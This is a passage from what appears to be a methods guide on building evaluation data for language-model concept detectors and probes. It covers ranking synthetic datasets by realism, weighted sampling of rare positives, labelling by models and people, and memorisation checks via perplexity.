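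Unlabelled human text is much easier to collect than labelled text, and it can help a researcher choose between generated sets. In *SYNQUE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested ways to make this choice without training a detector on each set. One method trains a classifier to tell the generated texts from the real ones. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the closer the set is to real text. In another method, a language model lists similarities and differences between the generated and real texts, and a second model uses the list to rate how real each generated text looks.

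In one test, eight types of prompt and four models produced 32 sets of financial tweets, and a sentiment classifier was trained on each set. F1 on real tweets averaged 49.6% across all the classifiers, 55.3% for those trained on the three sets that were hardest to tell from real text, and 52.0% for those trained on the three sets that the language model rated highest. Gains were similar for database queries but close to zero for most methods on images and web navigation.

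More real examples made the rankings more reliable. For database queries, the rank correlation between the classifier-based measure and actual performance rose from 0.16 with 25 real examples to 0.59 with 50, so a ranking based on very few examples may be little better than chance.

None of these tests involved concept detection, and a set of examples can look realistic while its labels are wrong. The method is therefore best for narrowing a list of prompts before checking labels by hand. The written list of differences may be the most useful part, because a researcher can add the missing features to the next prompt. Comparing topics, as described earlier, serves the same purpose. Checkervarty's experiments suggest that prompts based on real examples can improve a probe considerably.

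### When human text is hard to get or hard to trust

For a rare concept, finding 100 positives by reading random texts may take too long. Searching by keyword is faster but finds only the obvious cases. A compromise is to rank 10,000 posts with a crude detector, then label the top 500 and a random 500 of the other 9,500. Each post from the second group counts 19 times in the score, because it represents 19 posts. The crude detector must differ from the one under test, or the sample will contain few of the positives the tested detector misses. The weighting also widens the confidence interval, so the Hanley–McNeil formula no longer applies directly.

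Researchers may not be allowed to see private text, but the organisation that holds it can sometimes label the text and run the detector itself. It can then share only the scores and labels, which are enough to compute an AUROC. Sending the text to an outside language model for labelling would disclose it to a third party.

Human-written sets also have gaps. For example, none of the six outside datasets in the high-stakes study is a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. Language models may also have written some of the supposedly human text, since crowd workers can use them to write, as Møller and colleagues point out. It helps to record when and how people wrote the texts.

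A model can also label human-written text, as GPT-4o did for those six datasets. The researchers' ratings agreed with GPT-4o's on 93% of medical reports but only 75% of the prompts written to provoke harmful replies. Checkervarty used a stricter procedure for the instruction-following tests, keeping a pair only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both agreed with the intended labels, and checked 30 to 40% of the examples by hand. People can label every example in a test of 200 short texts, since at one minute per text each reader needs less than three and a half hours.

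The probed model may have seen public text during training, in which case its activations on that text may not be typical. McKenzie and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts more easily. Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity of 6.3 on the public chatbot conversations and 6.0 on the doctor–patient ones, compared with 10.4 on the newly generated test messages. The lower perplexities could be a sign of earlier exposure, but long conversations are also easier to predict than short messages.

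The model could not have memorised the stakes labels because the team created them for the study. Memorisation is a greater risk with datasets published with their labels, especially when a prompted model is one of the detectors. Using texts written after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem. If a detector scores much higher on older public texts than on new ones of the same kind, the new ones give a better estimate of its performance.
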